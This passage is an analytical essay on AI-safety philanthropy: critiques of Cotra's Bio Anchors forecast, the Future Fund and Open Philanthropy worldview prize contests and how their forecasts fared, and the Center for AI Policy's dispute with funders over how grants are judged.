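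### Lin's two objections

In April 2022 Jennifer Lin, an outsider, wrote a review that later won a top prize in the criticism contest. *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (Lin, 2022) reproduces the judges' summary of her two main objections.

One was that the methods of 2022 might not scale up to AGI. Three of the anchors assume that a brain-like network will become transformative if developers make it large enough and train it for long enough. If the methods have a limit that more computation can't overcome, the forecast date will pass without transformative AI.

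Lin's other objection was to using evolution as an upper bound on the computation needed for AGI, as some people did. They argued that evolution found human intelligence by blind search, so a computer that did as much searching ought to find something similar. Lin replied that programmers would first have to specify what to search through. Programmers do not know how to define a set of designs that includes one capable of becoming AGI but is small enough to search efficiently. If they choose the wrong set, even 10⁴¹ operations may find nothing.

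One of the contest's judges wrote afterwards that the review had made them less convinced by the evolutionary estimate. A reader who liked the explanation of the forecast complained that Lin had treated some of her own ideas so briefly that they seemed like intuitions. Another reader thought the disagreement depended entirely on one probability, the chance that the brain relies on a special design that current methods would never find. He guessed that Lin put it at about 50% and Cotra at about 10%, and said his own 5% was generous.

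If he described the dispute correctly, a funder persuaded by Lin would have expected transformative AI later and might reasonably have felt less urgency. Raising the share that Cotra reserved for "none of the anchors" from 10% to 50%, and shrinking the rest in proportion, would cut a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050 to 28%. Neither of Lin's objections addressed the estimate of how quickly algorithms would improve, which turned out to matter most.

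### The Future Fund's offer

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about AI. Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that the fund's interest in AI depended on difficult judgement calls that outsiders had not examined enough. He strongly suspected that the fund was making at least one large mistake, and said that finding it would change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

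The fund published three probabilities, all Beckstead's own, and promised $500,000 for an analysis that moved any of them to a stated threshold, with more for larger changes.

| Claim | Fund's estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| Developers build AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, people lose control of it and humanity dies out or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% | 35% |

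The contest was a much sharper test than a general call for criticism because entrants knew what the funder believed, how far they had to move it and in which directions they could win. Its main weakness was that the fund itself would judge whether it had changed its mind. Beckstead admitted that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on a cause would recognise that doing so had been a mistake. As a check, a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting short-term events, would read some of the most popular entries and name anyone who should have won but had not.

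Readers pointed out that someone who accepted all three numbers could not win by arguing that the fund was supporting the wrong kinds of AI safety work, or that another cause was even more important. One reader noted that the fund might change its grants just as much if it learned that making AI safe would cost ten times more or less than it had assumed. Beckstead answered that the fund had wanted to begin with something it could judge fairly cleanly. Another reader complained that the fund had not explained its reasons in enough detail for critics to attack them, and worried that it would treat unclaimed prizes as evidence that it was right.

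FTX collapsed before the December deadline, and the fund's team resigned. Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay any prizes and advised entrants to save their work for a contest at Open Philanthropy.

### Open Philanthropy's smaller version

Open Philanthropy (2022) promised a new contest, partly so that people who had already started would not have wasted their effort. It would have less money, different judges and different criteria for winning. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 in six prizes for "novel considerations" that could influence its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It accepted work published since 23 September 2022, the day the Future Fund had announced its prize. The contest had no published probabilities for entrants to try to change, and the judges were Open Philanthropy employees, with no outside panel to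 check the result.

Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries and these winners:

| Prize | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun efforts to control it |
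| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI has less than a 1% chance of learning to fake good behaviour by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Estimating the risk of an AI takeover from comparable cases |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | How uncertainty about each input affects estimates of AI risk |

The judges did not endorse everything in the winning entries, and they sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. Jason Schukraft wrote that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners.

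Open Philanthropy awarded the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters estimated the risks of human extinction. It called the results the "best recent challenge" to its views on AI. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it had already recommended grants of $6.3 million for the institute's future research.

A reader asked how far Open Philanthropy had changed its views. Schukraft replied that its staff held a range of opinions, and that even for the judges he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". Several readers then asked whether any entry had informed a judge in one of the ways listed in the rules, such as changing a probability or identifying the crux of a disagreement. One was upset because the results made it look as if Open Philanthropy was becoming less worried about AI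 at the worst possible time. They received no further answer, and Schukraft's announcement did not mention any grant that the contest had changed.

Schukraft was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, since the contest was looking for challenges. But arguing that AI was closer or more dangerous than Open Philanthropy believed would also have been a challenge. The Future Fund had offered money for moving two of its three numbers upwards. Yudkowsky argued that the outcome was predictable, because a funder can easily look open-minded by rewarding critics who are less alarmed than it is. His claim is hard to check without knowing how many of the 135 entries argued in each direction. If nearly all the good entries were sceptical, the judges could have chosen these winners without being biased.

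### What happened to the forecasts

By December 2026 nobody had built AI that met Cotra's definition of transformative, so it is too early to judge her predicted date. The inputs to her model are easier to check. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which Alexander published in February 2026, compares them with figures from the research group Epoch AI. It also covers a 2023 update by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, which accounted for AI speeding up its own development and moved the middle estimate from 2053 to 2043.

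| Growth each year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Both together | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(The 2.8 follows from the other two numbers in its column.) Small differences in yearly growth have large effects when the total increase needed is so large. Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times as much effective computation as GPT-3. Developers would reach that level in about 22 years, in 2042, if effective computation multiplies by 3.6 each year, and in about 12 years, in 2032, if it multiplies by 10.7. Correcting only the growth in computation brings the date forward to about 2038, while correcting only the efficiency of algorithms brings it to 2033.

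So one bad estimate, of algorithmic progress, caused most of the forecast's error. Cotra had taken it mainly from a single study of image-recognition systems and then lowered it. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist quoted that admission in an early critique and complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things". His main objection, that the forecast assumed computer chips would keep improving, has mattered much less. But a funder that took his complaint about her priorities seriously could have paid for a few months' work on the weakest number in its most influential forecast.

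Other critics were also right to argue for earlier dates. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that either existing methods would work sooner than Cotra thought or researchers would invent better ones. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, thought that algorithms would improve faster and that the model was overconfident. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, called Cotra's framework the best available and, using his own numbers, got a middle estimate of about 2030. A reader commenting on the Future Fund's announcement suggested at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2043, which would have passed the upper threshold. Karnofsky now puts the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 at more than 50%. If the Future Fund had survived and reached a similar view, it might have paid at least $500,000 to someone who argued that reader's case well.

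Lin's first objection has held up less well so far, since larger models and more training have kept producing more capable AI. It could still prove right if progress stalls before reaching transformative AI. Her second objection remains untested because nobody has tried to rerun evolution on a computer. But it matters less now that developers seem unlikely to need anything like 10⁴¹ operations.

The superforecasters did badly on the questions that have since been settled. According to a reply to Yudkowsky, they predicted in 2022 that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million in 2024 and only $100 million in 2030. Cotra had predicted runs costing $1 billion by 2025, and her spending forecasts proved fairly accurate. The superforecasters also gave AI only about a 5% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Open Philanthropy's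 "best recent challenge" therefore came from people who greatly underestimated how fast AI would advance, though these misses do not refute their low estimates of extinction risk.

Yudkowsky suspected that the forecasters had sensed which kind of disagreement Open Philanthropy wanted. A commenter answered that if they had been trying to please it, they would have predicted faster AI progress, as its own staff did. Forecasters whom Open Philanthropy paid through another company also underestimated progress. Yudkowsky partly accepted this argument. More likely, almost everyone was too cautious, and outsiders who knew less about AI were even more cautious.

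The entry about financial markets argued from interest rates that investors did not expect transformative AI soon, which could mean either that it was far off or that investors were wrong. The commenter noted that some of Open Philanthropy's advisers had since made unusually high returns by betting on faster AI progress than the market expected. The other five winning entries were mostly about the dangers of AI, and events have not settled their claims, because both sceptics and most people worried about AI would have predicted no catastrophe by 2026.

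Three prizes went to challenges that directly addressed timing: Lin's $20,000, the $50,000 for the markets entry and the institute's $75,000. All three supported later dates, but the evidence since then has favoured earlier ones. Judges can be right to reward a good argument whose conclusion later looks wrong, but a funder that had moved its views towards these winning entries would have become less accurate. Several critics who were closer to the truth wrote without pay.

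Open Philanthropy's own researchers also did better than its prizewinners. Cotra moved her middle estimate to 2040 in August 2022, before either contest about AI opened. An engineer who worked on Davidson's update said its basic argument was in place by December 2021. Cotra has since left for METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, and continues to underestimate progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a post on Planned Obsolescence, the blog where she writes, found that her January forecasts for software were already much too conservative by March. In August, the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted.

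### Was the method sound?

Critics still disagree about whether Cotra's method was good apart from one bad input. Astral Codex Ten argues that it was, because correcting that input gives dates close to what many forecasters now expect. Removing the strangest anchors barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) rejects this defence. Its author compares the forecast to an economist's growth estimate that includes the return of Christ at one extreme and gifts from aliens at the other. The extremes might cancel out, but nobody would trust the economist's middle figures. Rough estimates work when each step is off by about a factor of two, but averaging several estimates does not help if the process that produced them is not grounded in reality. The author also thinks the Bio Anchors report probably made the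 EA movement's policies worse.

Another flaw came to light only in 2026, when Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relayed a comment by David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated that AI was a few hundred times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons had nothing to do with the state of AI in 2020, and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Alexander asked whether everyone had just missed this. By then the forecast had been public for more than five years and had attracted a prizewinning review and many other critiques.

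Whether a forecast looks right also depends on how success is defined. Matthew Barnett, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, argued in December 2025 that 2050 was still a reasonable estimate for AI that makes the economy grow by 20 to 30% a year, and gave 2045 as his own. AI could do most intellectual work well before it had that effect. Yudkowsky's record is also hard to score. In 2017 he made a half-joking bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030, but he said his real answer to Cotra was that nobody knew.

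### Did the beliefs steer the money?

A former grantee agreed with Yudkowsky that Open Philanthropy thought around 2020 that powerful AI was roughly 30 years away and had a 10% chance of causing utter ruin. But the former grantee and other commenters denied that it had made grants on that basis. They said many staff thought they could do the most good in scenarios where AI came sooner and was more dangerous, so staff aimed much of the money at those scenarios. Their main evidence was Karnofsky's 2016 statement about a 10% chance by 2036, rather than a breakdown of grants. This did not persuade Yudkowsky, who thought that a funder preparing for early AI "just in case" would mostly pay for papers that did more harm than good.

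Karnofsky replied that a good forecast is different from a good decision. While overseeing the AI grants from 2016 to 2022, he had spent a lot of time asking what the funder should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He also thought copying the people with the shortest timelines would often have made the grants worse, because many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less work on policy.

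If he is right, better forecasts of when AI will arrive would have changed Open Philanthropy's grants much less than Yudkowsky supposes, and a contest to improve those forecasts was never likely to improve the grants much. The Future Fund, by contrast, had expected a changed probability to redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. A funder could test this on its own portfolio by asking entrants which grants it should add or drop if AI were due ten years sooner.

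## What do rejected applicants and insiders say the funders get wrong?

Rejected applicants complain about how the funder judged their proposal and how little it told them. They rarely argue about when powerful AI will arrive. Jason Green-Lowe made the most detailed complaint of this kind in 2025. He led the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for binding safety rules on the most advanced AI systems. CAIP closed by June that year, after the large AI safety funders declined to keep it going.

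Green-Lowe says CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years, with an average of about six full-time staff. It was featured in 46 mainstream news pieces. Three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed. He would not name the offices because that would breach Washington's norms, so outsiders cannot check the edits.

Green-Lowe's series of seven posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, argues that the funders pay for too much research and too little political advocacy. It blames this on grantmakers who know little about politics and choose grants too informally. Green-Lowe had an interest in the changes he wanted, which would have helped CAIP more than almost anyone. He showed the last two posts to the five largest funders a week before publishing them, and wrote that their corrections did not affect his main points.

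### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe estimated that the equivalent of 202.5 people worked full time on research into American AI governance, and 55.75 on advocacy. Using organisations' websites and some help from LinkedIn, he classed fellows and policy analysts as researchers and people in jobs such as government relations and communications as advocates, and divided managers and support staff between the two. He kept the list private because some organisations prefer not to advertise their interest in AI risk, but offered to consider showing it to people with a specific objection.

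The ratio depends on whom he included. The first row below is his own count, and the others change one choice at a time.

| Version of the count | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's own | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Adding CAIP's ten staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Adding Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Adding 64 researchers at three British organisations | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
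| Moving a fifth of the researchers to advocacy | 162 | 96.25 | 1.7 |

Leaving out Epoch and the British researchers lowered the ratio, which counts in Green-Lowe's favour because he stood to gain from a higher one. Leaving out CAIP raised it, and he did so because he expected its staff to lose their jobs. The bigger uncertainty is how the "researchers" spend their time. If a fifth of them spend it persuading officials, the ratio falls by more than half. Green-Lowe made a smaller allowance, assuming that every researcher spends a tenth of their time on advocacy and does it half as well as a professional, which gives about 2.8 to one. The field probably did employ more researchers than advocates, but nobody can tell from job titles by how much.

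A former CAIP employee tried to measure the same imbalance in funding terms. Based on public grant lists, less than 2% of AI safety funding appeared to go to direct lobbying. Allowing for unlisted grants, the former employee thought the true share was between 1% and 15%, and the best guess of someone familiar with the field's funding was 2.5%. The range is wide because funders often keep political grants private, as an LTFF manager had said of that fund's most notable advocacy grants.

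Green-Lowe thought the ratio was backwards, because a policy paper achieves little until somebody turns it into a bill and takes the bill to Congress. Similarly, a building site with 1,000 workers can keep a surveyor busy, but a site with two workers would do better to have the surveyor hang doors. Most of the papers he had seen did not comment on any particular law.

The comparison works only if advocates are the main users of research, but officials and AI companies can act on a paper directly. The number of researchers a field needs also depends partly on how many important questions are still open. Green-Lowe thought researchers had answered enough of these questions for the field to act. He listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in detail or taken to decision-makers.

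Open Philanthropy openly took the other side of this argument. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its AI governance and policy team, wrote in late 2024 that the team was very uncertain about how large the risks were, when they might arrive and what would reduce them. It had therefore mostly funded training and basic knowledge, and had put less into advocating specific measures. Green-Lowe's explanation, that funders favour research because of unconscious bias, omits this stated reason.

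In mid-2026 the head of the think tank CeSIA took up Green-Lowe's argument in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. The post repeats his ratio of 3.6 without a new count, so it does not independently confirm the figure, but it adds evidence that safety advocates are scarce. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. The post discloses a conflict of interest much like Green-Lowe's, since CeSIA does the kind of work it recommends. But others in the field had also shifted toward this view. AI safety leaders surveyed at a summit in February 2026 named advocacy, policy and governance as the top priorities.

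### The grantmakers' own careers

Green-Lowe attributed the imbalance to grantmakers favouring the kind of work they used to do. He read the public biographies of people who appeared to evaluate AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF and SFF. He counted someone as an expert in political advocacy only if they had worked full-time in politics or government for several years and had spent some of that time trying to persuade people of a position.

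Green-Lowe counted one clearly qualified person as a full expert, five close calls as half an expert each, and ten people with about a year's experience as 15% of an expert each, for a total of five advocates. He counted 19 researchers, made up of 15 people with mainly academic backgrounds, half of each close call, and half of each of three people with a little political experience. That gives 3.8 researchers per advocate.

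This figure is much less certain than it looks. The close calls included unfilled jobs at Longview. The ratio would be 2.2 to one if all five turned out to be advocates, and 8.6 to one if all five turned out to be researchers. On any of these counts, though, very few of the people judging lobbying groups had lobbied for a living.

The funders ask outsiders for advice, but Green-Lowe said that many of these advisers were junior, such as people on their first fellowship in Congress, and that grantmakers did not have to explain in writing why they had overruled an adviser. He acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after it rejected CAIP.

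The census shows that grantmakers with research backgrounds mostly funded research. It does not show that their backgrounds were the cause, because most people in this young field, grantmakers and grantees alike, started out as researchers. SFF's record slightly supports Green-Lowe's theory. He rated its evaluators above average in political experience, and SFF had funded CAIP and several other lobbying groups. But Open Philanthropy, which had less political experience by his count, had also recommended a large grant to a lobbying group, Americans for Responsible Innovation.

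Green-Lowe also complained that he found nobody on the AI safety teams who had evaluated grants at a conventional foundation. Longview employed someone with a decade of this experience at the Carnegie Corporation, but he worked on nuclear security. Green-Lowe wanted funders to keep advertising jobs until they had hired at least ten experienced political advocates and ten mainstream grantmakers.

Oliver Habryka, who had helped manage the LTFF and runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, answered that few competent people want to be full-time grantmakers, though many will do it for ten hours a week. A fund then spends as long checking a recruit's judgement as it would for a full-time post, but gets a quarter of the hours from someone who tends to leave sooner. High salaries might help, but people around nonprofits tend to see them as a sign of self-dealing.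 Green-Lowe asked why funds could not hire conventional grantmakers to examine budgets and performance targets, and leave the technical questions to part-time advisers. That seems feasible when the applicant is an established organisation like CAIP. It would help less with the LTFF's typical grant, a stipend for one person, because there is little to examine except the person and the research idea.

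### What the rejection letters contained

Green-Lowe published the letters in which Open Philanthropy and Longview turned CAIP down, and quoted from other funders' replies.

Open Philanthropy wrote the most. It praised CAIP's policy thinking and called its lobbying record "better than we initially thought", but doubted its "political aptitudes". It said lobbying groups faced an "especially high bar" because tax rules and political sensitivities made money for them scarce. It also said several other organisations were now doing great work.

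Longview wrote that it knew of more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. Macroscopic said it had consulted advisers and decided against a grant. The LTFF sent a standard reply saying it had too many applications to give feedback. SFF passed on anonymous comments from its evaluators, one of whom admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me".

The tax argument is sound but limited. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that may lobby freely but whose donors cannot deduct their gifts. Suppose a donor saves 35 cents in tax on every dollar given to an ordinary charity. A $1 million gift for research then costs the donor $650,000, while the same gift for lobbying costs the full $1 million. The lobbying has to do about one and a half times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. Money already held by a foundation or a donor-advised fund often cannot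 go to a lobbying group at all. The former CAIP employee estimated that such rules make 38% of American giving unavailable to lobbying groups.

None of this told Green-Lowe what standard CAIP had to meet or how far short it fell. Open Philanthropy publishes six criteria for AI governance grants: the applicant's theory of change, track record, strategic judgement and awareness of risks, and the project's cost-effectiveness and scale. He could match the letter to at most three of them. Open Philanthropy's staff may have considered all six and mentioned only the decisive ones, but Green-Lowe had no way to tell.

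Soren Messner-Zidell, a senior director at the Brookings Institution with more than 15 years' experience in public advocacy, negotiated with Open Philanthropy for several weeks over a communications project, but he too was rejected without a detailed explanation. Apart Research, which works on AI safety, wrote that it had been "somewhat unlucky" with the depth of the funder's reviews and had missed the chance to respond to its doubts.

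The explanations may be vague partly because the true reasons are personal. A grantmaker has written that when funders reject a project within their scope, it is usually because they have doubts about the applicant or the applicant's fit with the project. Open Philanthropy's remark that CAIP's strengths were "an imperfect match for its activities" looks like a polite way of saying this. Frank feedback would be more useful to applicants, but many grantmakers would dread writing it, especially in a field where they may later meet the applicant at a conference.

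### The case for scoring, and the replies

Green-Lowe had spent five years at HomeBase, an organisation that ran yearly funding competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. Federal law required it to publish its criteria and score applications against them, and everyone could see the scores afterwards. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, up to three for getting its clients health insurance and up to two for helping them raise their incomes. When HomeBase could not count something, it described in detail what it wanted and averaged the ratings of independent judges.

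He wanted AI safety funders to do the same by publishing criteria and weights, scoring each application, and overruling the result if they had a good reason and wrote it down. He estimated that a funder giving away $100 million a year could spend about $600,000 of it on such a system, enough for a couple of full-time staff.

When he raised this with an LTFF manager, the manager doubted that "a single functional fund in the world" had formal criteria. HomeBase and the private foundations whose rubrics Green-Lowe collected are counterexamples. The ARM Fund, which grew out of the LTFF, also lists what it looks for, but without weights. The list includes a clear theory of change, a good track record, useful information for future grants and a low risk of doing harm.

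According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), one manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could then add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold, which had been between 2.0 and 2.5 but had risen to 2.9 by August 2023 because donations were short. If three managers had scored an application 4, 3 and 1, its average of 2.67 would have been enough for a grant earlier that year but not in August. A rejected applicant who did not know the threshold could easily have misunderstood why the fund turned them down.

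The Long-Term Future Fund acknowledged that the scores were precise only near the threshold, since its managers were mainly judging whether a grant would pass. Green-Lowe objected that one number per manager is still an unexplained opinion. Averaging the scores reduces the effect of any one manager's quirks but not of a preference that all the managers share, which was the problem he cared about. The fund also published 20 invented but typical grants to show donors what it might support at different budgets. Many were for research or study, and none was for lobbying.

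Another grantmaker told Green-Lowe that applicants would game published targets. If a funder rewarded meetings with Congress, lobbyists would arrange hundreds of pointless ones with junior staff. Green-Lowe answered that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and that inspectors still check restaurants even though the owners know what is on the checklist. But inspectors know that clean kitchens prevent food poisoning, whereas nobody has established how many meetings, of what kind, it takes to change a law. Green-Lowe's own fundraising appeal also lends support to the grantmaker's worry, because he conceded in it that even an unwelcome group can usually get a meeting or two with a low-level staff member. He had better evidence that Congress took CAIP seriously, which was that senior staff met with it repeatedly and asked for its advice. A good rubric would reward that and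 give few points for the total of 406 meetings.

### A rubric applied to two grants

Suppose a funder has $200,000 left and two applicants each want all of it. One, a legal researcher, would write papers on how antitrust law affects safety agreements between AI companies. This would be a larger version of a $2,500 project among the LTFF's typical grants. The other, a lobbying group, would hold 40 meetings with congressional offices. CAIP held about that many per $200,000, assuming the roughly $2 million that Green-Lowe mentions all went to meetings.

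The funder scores both out of ten on five criteria adapted from those of the ARM Fund and Open Philanthropy. The scores here are invented.

| Criterion | Research | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of change: who will act on the work, and how | 4 | 8 |
| Track record | 8 | 5 |
| Output for the money | 7 | 7 |
| Need for this funder's money | 6 | 8 |
| Low risk of doing harm | 9 | 4 |
| **Average with equal weights** | **6.8** | **6.4** |
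| **Average with 40% on theory of change and 15% on each of the rest** | **6.1** | **6.8** |

If the criteria are weighted equally, the research proposal wins. The lobbyists would at least learn that they lost the grant because of their record and the risk of harm, and could respond to both points. After fifty applications, the funder could check whether it always marked lobbying groups down for risk. A reviewer who simply preferred researchers would have to express that preference as a specific number, which colleagues could challenge.

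But the lobbying wins if the funder gives more weight to theory of change, and learning more about the two applicants won't settle how much weight to give it. The rubric also can't compare papers with meetings, because a seven for output only means that an applicant offers decent value compared with others of its kind. Adding up points also favours projects that are fairly good at everything, which is a poor fit for a hits-based funder.

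A common unit would avoid the problem of weights. An LTFF manager once suggested to Green-Lowe that funders could count "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. If the 40 meetings have one chance in 10,000 of producing a law that lowers the risk by one percentage point, the grant averts one micro-doom. At one chance in 1,000 it averts ten, and at one in 100,000 it averts a tenth of one. Nobody has data to show which estimate is right, and the papers would be at least as hard to score.

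The manager later concluded that estimating correctly was so hard that grantmakers mostly had to rely on "best guess qualitative judgements", and described this as the standard view among them. Green-Lowe thought even a rough estimate with honest error bars would be better than none. He added that if funders could not estimate to within a factor of ten, they should stop choosing between individual projects and support every plausible one in the most effective category, which he took to be advocacy. But a funder that cannot estimate what advocacy achieves to within a factor of ten cannot show that it is the best category.

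Written forecasts might be a more practical check than points or micro-dooms. Before making the grant, the funder could estimate the probability that one of the offices would adopt the group's wording within two years, or that an AI company would cite the papers. Comparing these forecasts with the outcomes would show which grantmakers predict well, though not how much risk a grant had averted. LTFF managers said in *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?* that they had sometimes noted informally what would convince them a grant had been a good idea, but had no formal process. One manager wanted to try quick forecasts for about half of the fund's grants.

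Scoring of any kind also suits open competitions better than grants that a funder starts itself, because those grants have no rival applications to be ranked against. One grantmaker expected most of the extra staff time from a hiring round to go to strategy and active grantmaking, such as finding someone to found an organisation the field lacks.

### What a rejection shows

Before Green-Lowe published his rejection, Muehlhauser had tried to stop people reading too much into rejections. He wrote that a decision to decline "says nothing about why we declined" and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. Open Philanthropy turned down the vast majority of opportunities. Very often it thought the work was good or important, but it was not the right funder or had other priorities that quarter. His team also passed proposals on to other donors and advised more than 20 of them, though they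 rejected most of its recommendations.

Other donors read rejections differently. When Green-Lowe asked the public for money, one commenter warned that eight funders and individual donors had already passed on CAIP. The commenter argued that these funders and donors probably knew things outsiders did not, and had strong reasons to keep their criticisms private. If the only obstacle had been that most funders find political advocacy politically difficult to support, the commenter reasoned, they would have quietly recommended CAIP to less constrained donors or publicly spoken well of it, as an Open Philanthropy employee had done for Lightcone.

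Both can be right. If a funder rejects 90% of the good projects it sees and 98% of the weak ones, a single rejection multiplies the odds that a project is weak by only 1.09, but eight independent rejections would roughly double them. The rejections of CAIP were probably not independent. One SFF evaluator had deferred to people in Washington, and another funder said it rejected CAIP partly because of what it had heard from third parties. If the same few people advised several funders, the eight rejections were much weaker evidence than the commenter supposed.

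Green-Lowe told the commenter that he would probably have accepted the verdict if a funder had named people CAIP had offended or explained which of its proposals were unrealistic, but no funder did either.

The former CAIP employee was more critical of the organisation than Green-Lowe had been, and said it hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. The employee also said that staff disagreed about how to pursue CAIP's mission and that two of the founding team left early. Several people who knew the funding world told the employee that these failings explained the rejections better than any general dislike of advocacy, and the employee came to give the failings more weight. None of those people thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

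A reader suspected that funders had lost confidence in CAIP when Green-Lowe's co-founder left in 2024. Green-Lowe agreed, and complained that they had relied far too heavily on this one fact. That may well have been unfair to CAIP, but his agreement weakens his broader theory, because if the departure put the funders off, the academic backgrounds of their staff mattered less.

Open Philanthropy's point that other groups were already doing the work is part of a more general disagreement about whether additional lobbying groups help. Funders worry that a weak group will use up time that officials might have given to a stronger one. But the head of CeSIA argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that officials need to hear a message several times from independent people before they believe it, so a funder should not treat a second or third group as redundant. The post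 cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective known methods of persuasion, moved voters' attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. Congressional staff may respond differently, since they meet lobbyists as part of their job. If repetition does work this way, though, the presence of other groups may have increased CAIP's counterfactual impact, whereas Open Philanthropy counted it against CAIP. The head of CeSIA thought CAIP's strategy was sound and did not know why it went unfunded.

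### Controversial and theoretical work

While Green-Lowe thought the funders were too attached to research, Habryka accused the largest of them of avoiding politically awkward work. He put this to Muehlhauser publicly in late 2024, aiming it mainly at Good Ventures, which decided whether to pay for the grants Open Philanthropy recommended. Habryka said Good Ventures had once accepted almost every recommendation but had since withdrawn from many important areas. He therefore wanted people to stop saying "Open Philanthropy is funding", because the phrase hid the difference between what the staff thought worthwhile and what the donors would support.

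His best example was work with American conservatives. Muehlhauser had written that policy work aimed at them was "especially urgent and neglected", and that his team regularly recommended it to several funders. A reader noticed that Muehlhauser had not named Good Ventures among them. He then confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, though he said the boundaries were fuzzy and might change. People deciding whether to start such a group needed to know this, but he disclosed it only because a reader asked.

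Muehlhauser denied that the restriction did much harm. He said other donors had millions of dollars available for this work, perhaps tens of millions, and that in years of searching his team had found only a few projects good enough to fund. Habryka replied that the team did not know most of the people who could do the work, partly because of the funders' own choices. The shortage of good proposals does not settle the argument, because it could mean either that few conservatives cared about AI risk or that those who did saw the field's main donor hold back and did something else.

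They also disagreed about how much the other donors mattered. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced, and offered to bet that its share for 2024 was above 90%. Muehlhauser said the 95% figure was wrong, particularly for his own team. Habryka's figure covered every field, including global health, and excluded money that other donors would have given anyway. He accepted that Good Ventures' share could be much lower in AI policy. By 2025 Coefficient's other donors were providing more than $200 million a year. Even if Good Ventures had doubled the roughly $600 million a year that Habryka attributed to it, the other donors' share would have been about 14%, though some of them might have made the same gifts without Coefficient's advice.

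Habryka has an interest in this dispute. Lightcone was among the organisations Open Philanthropy had declined to fund, and he has proposed alternatives to the existing funding system. But Muehlhauser, who was defending his employer and its main donor, confirmed the central fact about the conservative grants.

He more firmly rejected the idea that his team protected AI companies. He wrote that the leading companies were creating "enormous risks to humanity" with inadequate precautions, and that Open Philanthropy's grantees criticised them too rarely. A colleague then collected examples of staff and grantees criticising the companies. These examples show that a grantee could criticise an AI company and keep its funding. Habryka thought criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz was riskier.

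The technical complaint is that the largest funder prefers work with visible results to theory. The outsider who classified Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants found that most of the listed money went to testing AI models and very little to making them safe. Theorists could not easily get money from the LTFF either, though it said it tried to be "very willing to fund weird things". Its 20 typical grants included one for agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems reason and act, but that grant fell below the funding threshold at the time. The imaginary applicant had little to show for an earlier grant, however, so theory may not have been the obstacle.

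The complaint fits 2024 better than 2026, when Coefficient made its largest AI safety grant to Resolution for alignment research. It is not yet clear how much of that money will pay for theory.

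## What have political opponents' investigations found?

The funders' political opponents think the funders have bought far too much political influence, not too little as Green-Lowe thought, and that their cause is mistaken or harmful. These opponents became much more active after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher, announced in a thread on X that he was leaving Anthropic because of his fears about AI. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) puts the thread's views at 173 million. Within a week, Trump administration officials were attacking effective altruism by name.

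### Nearly $3 billion

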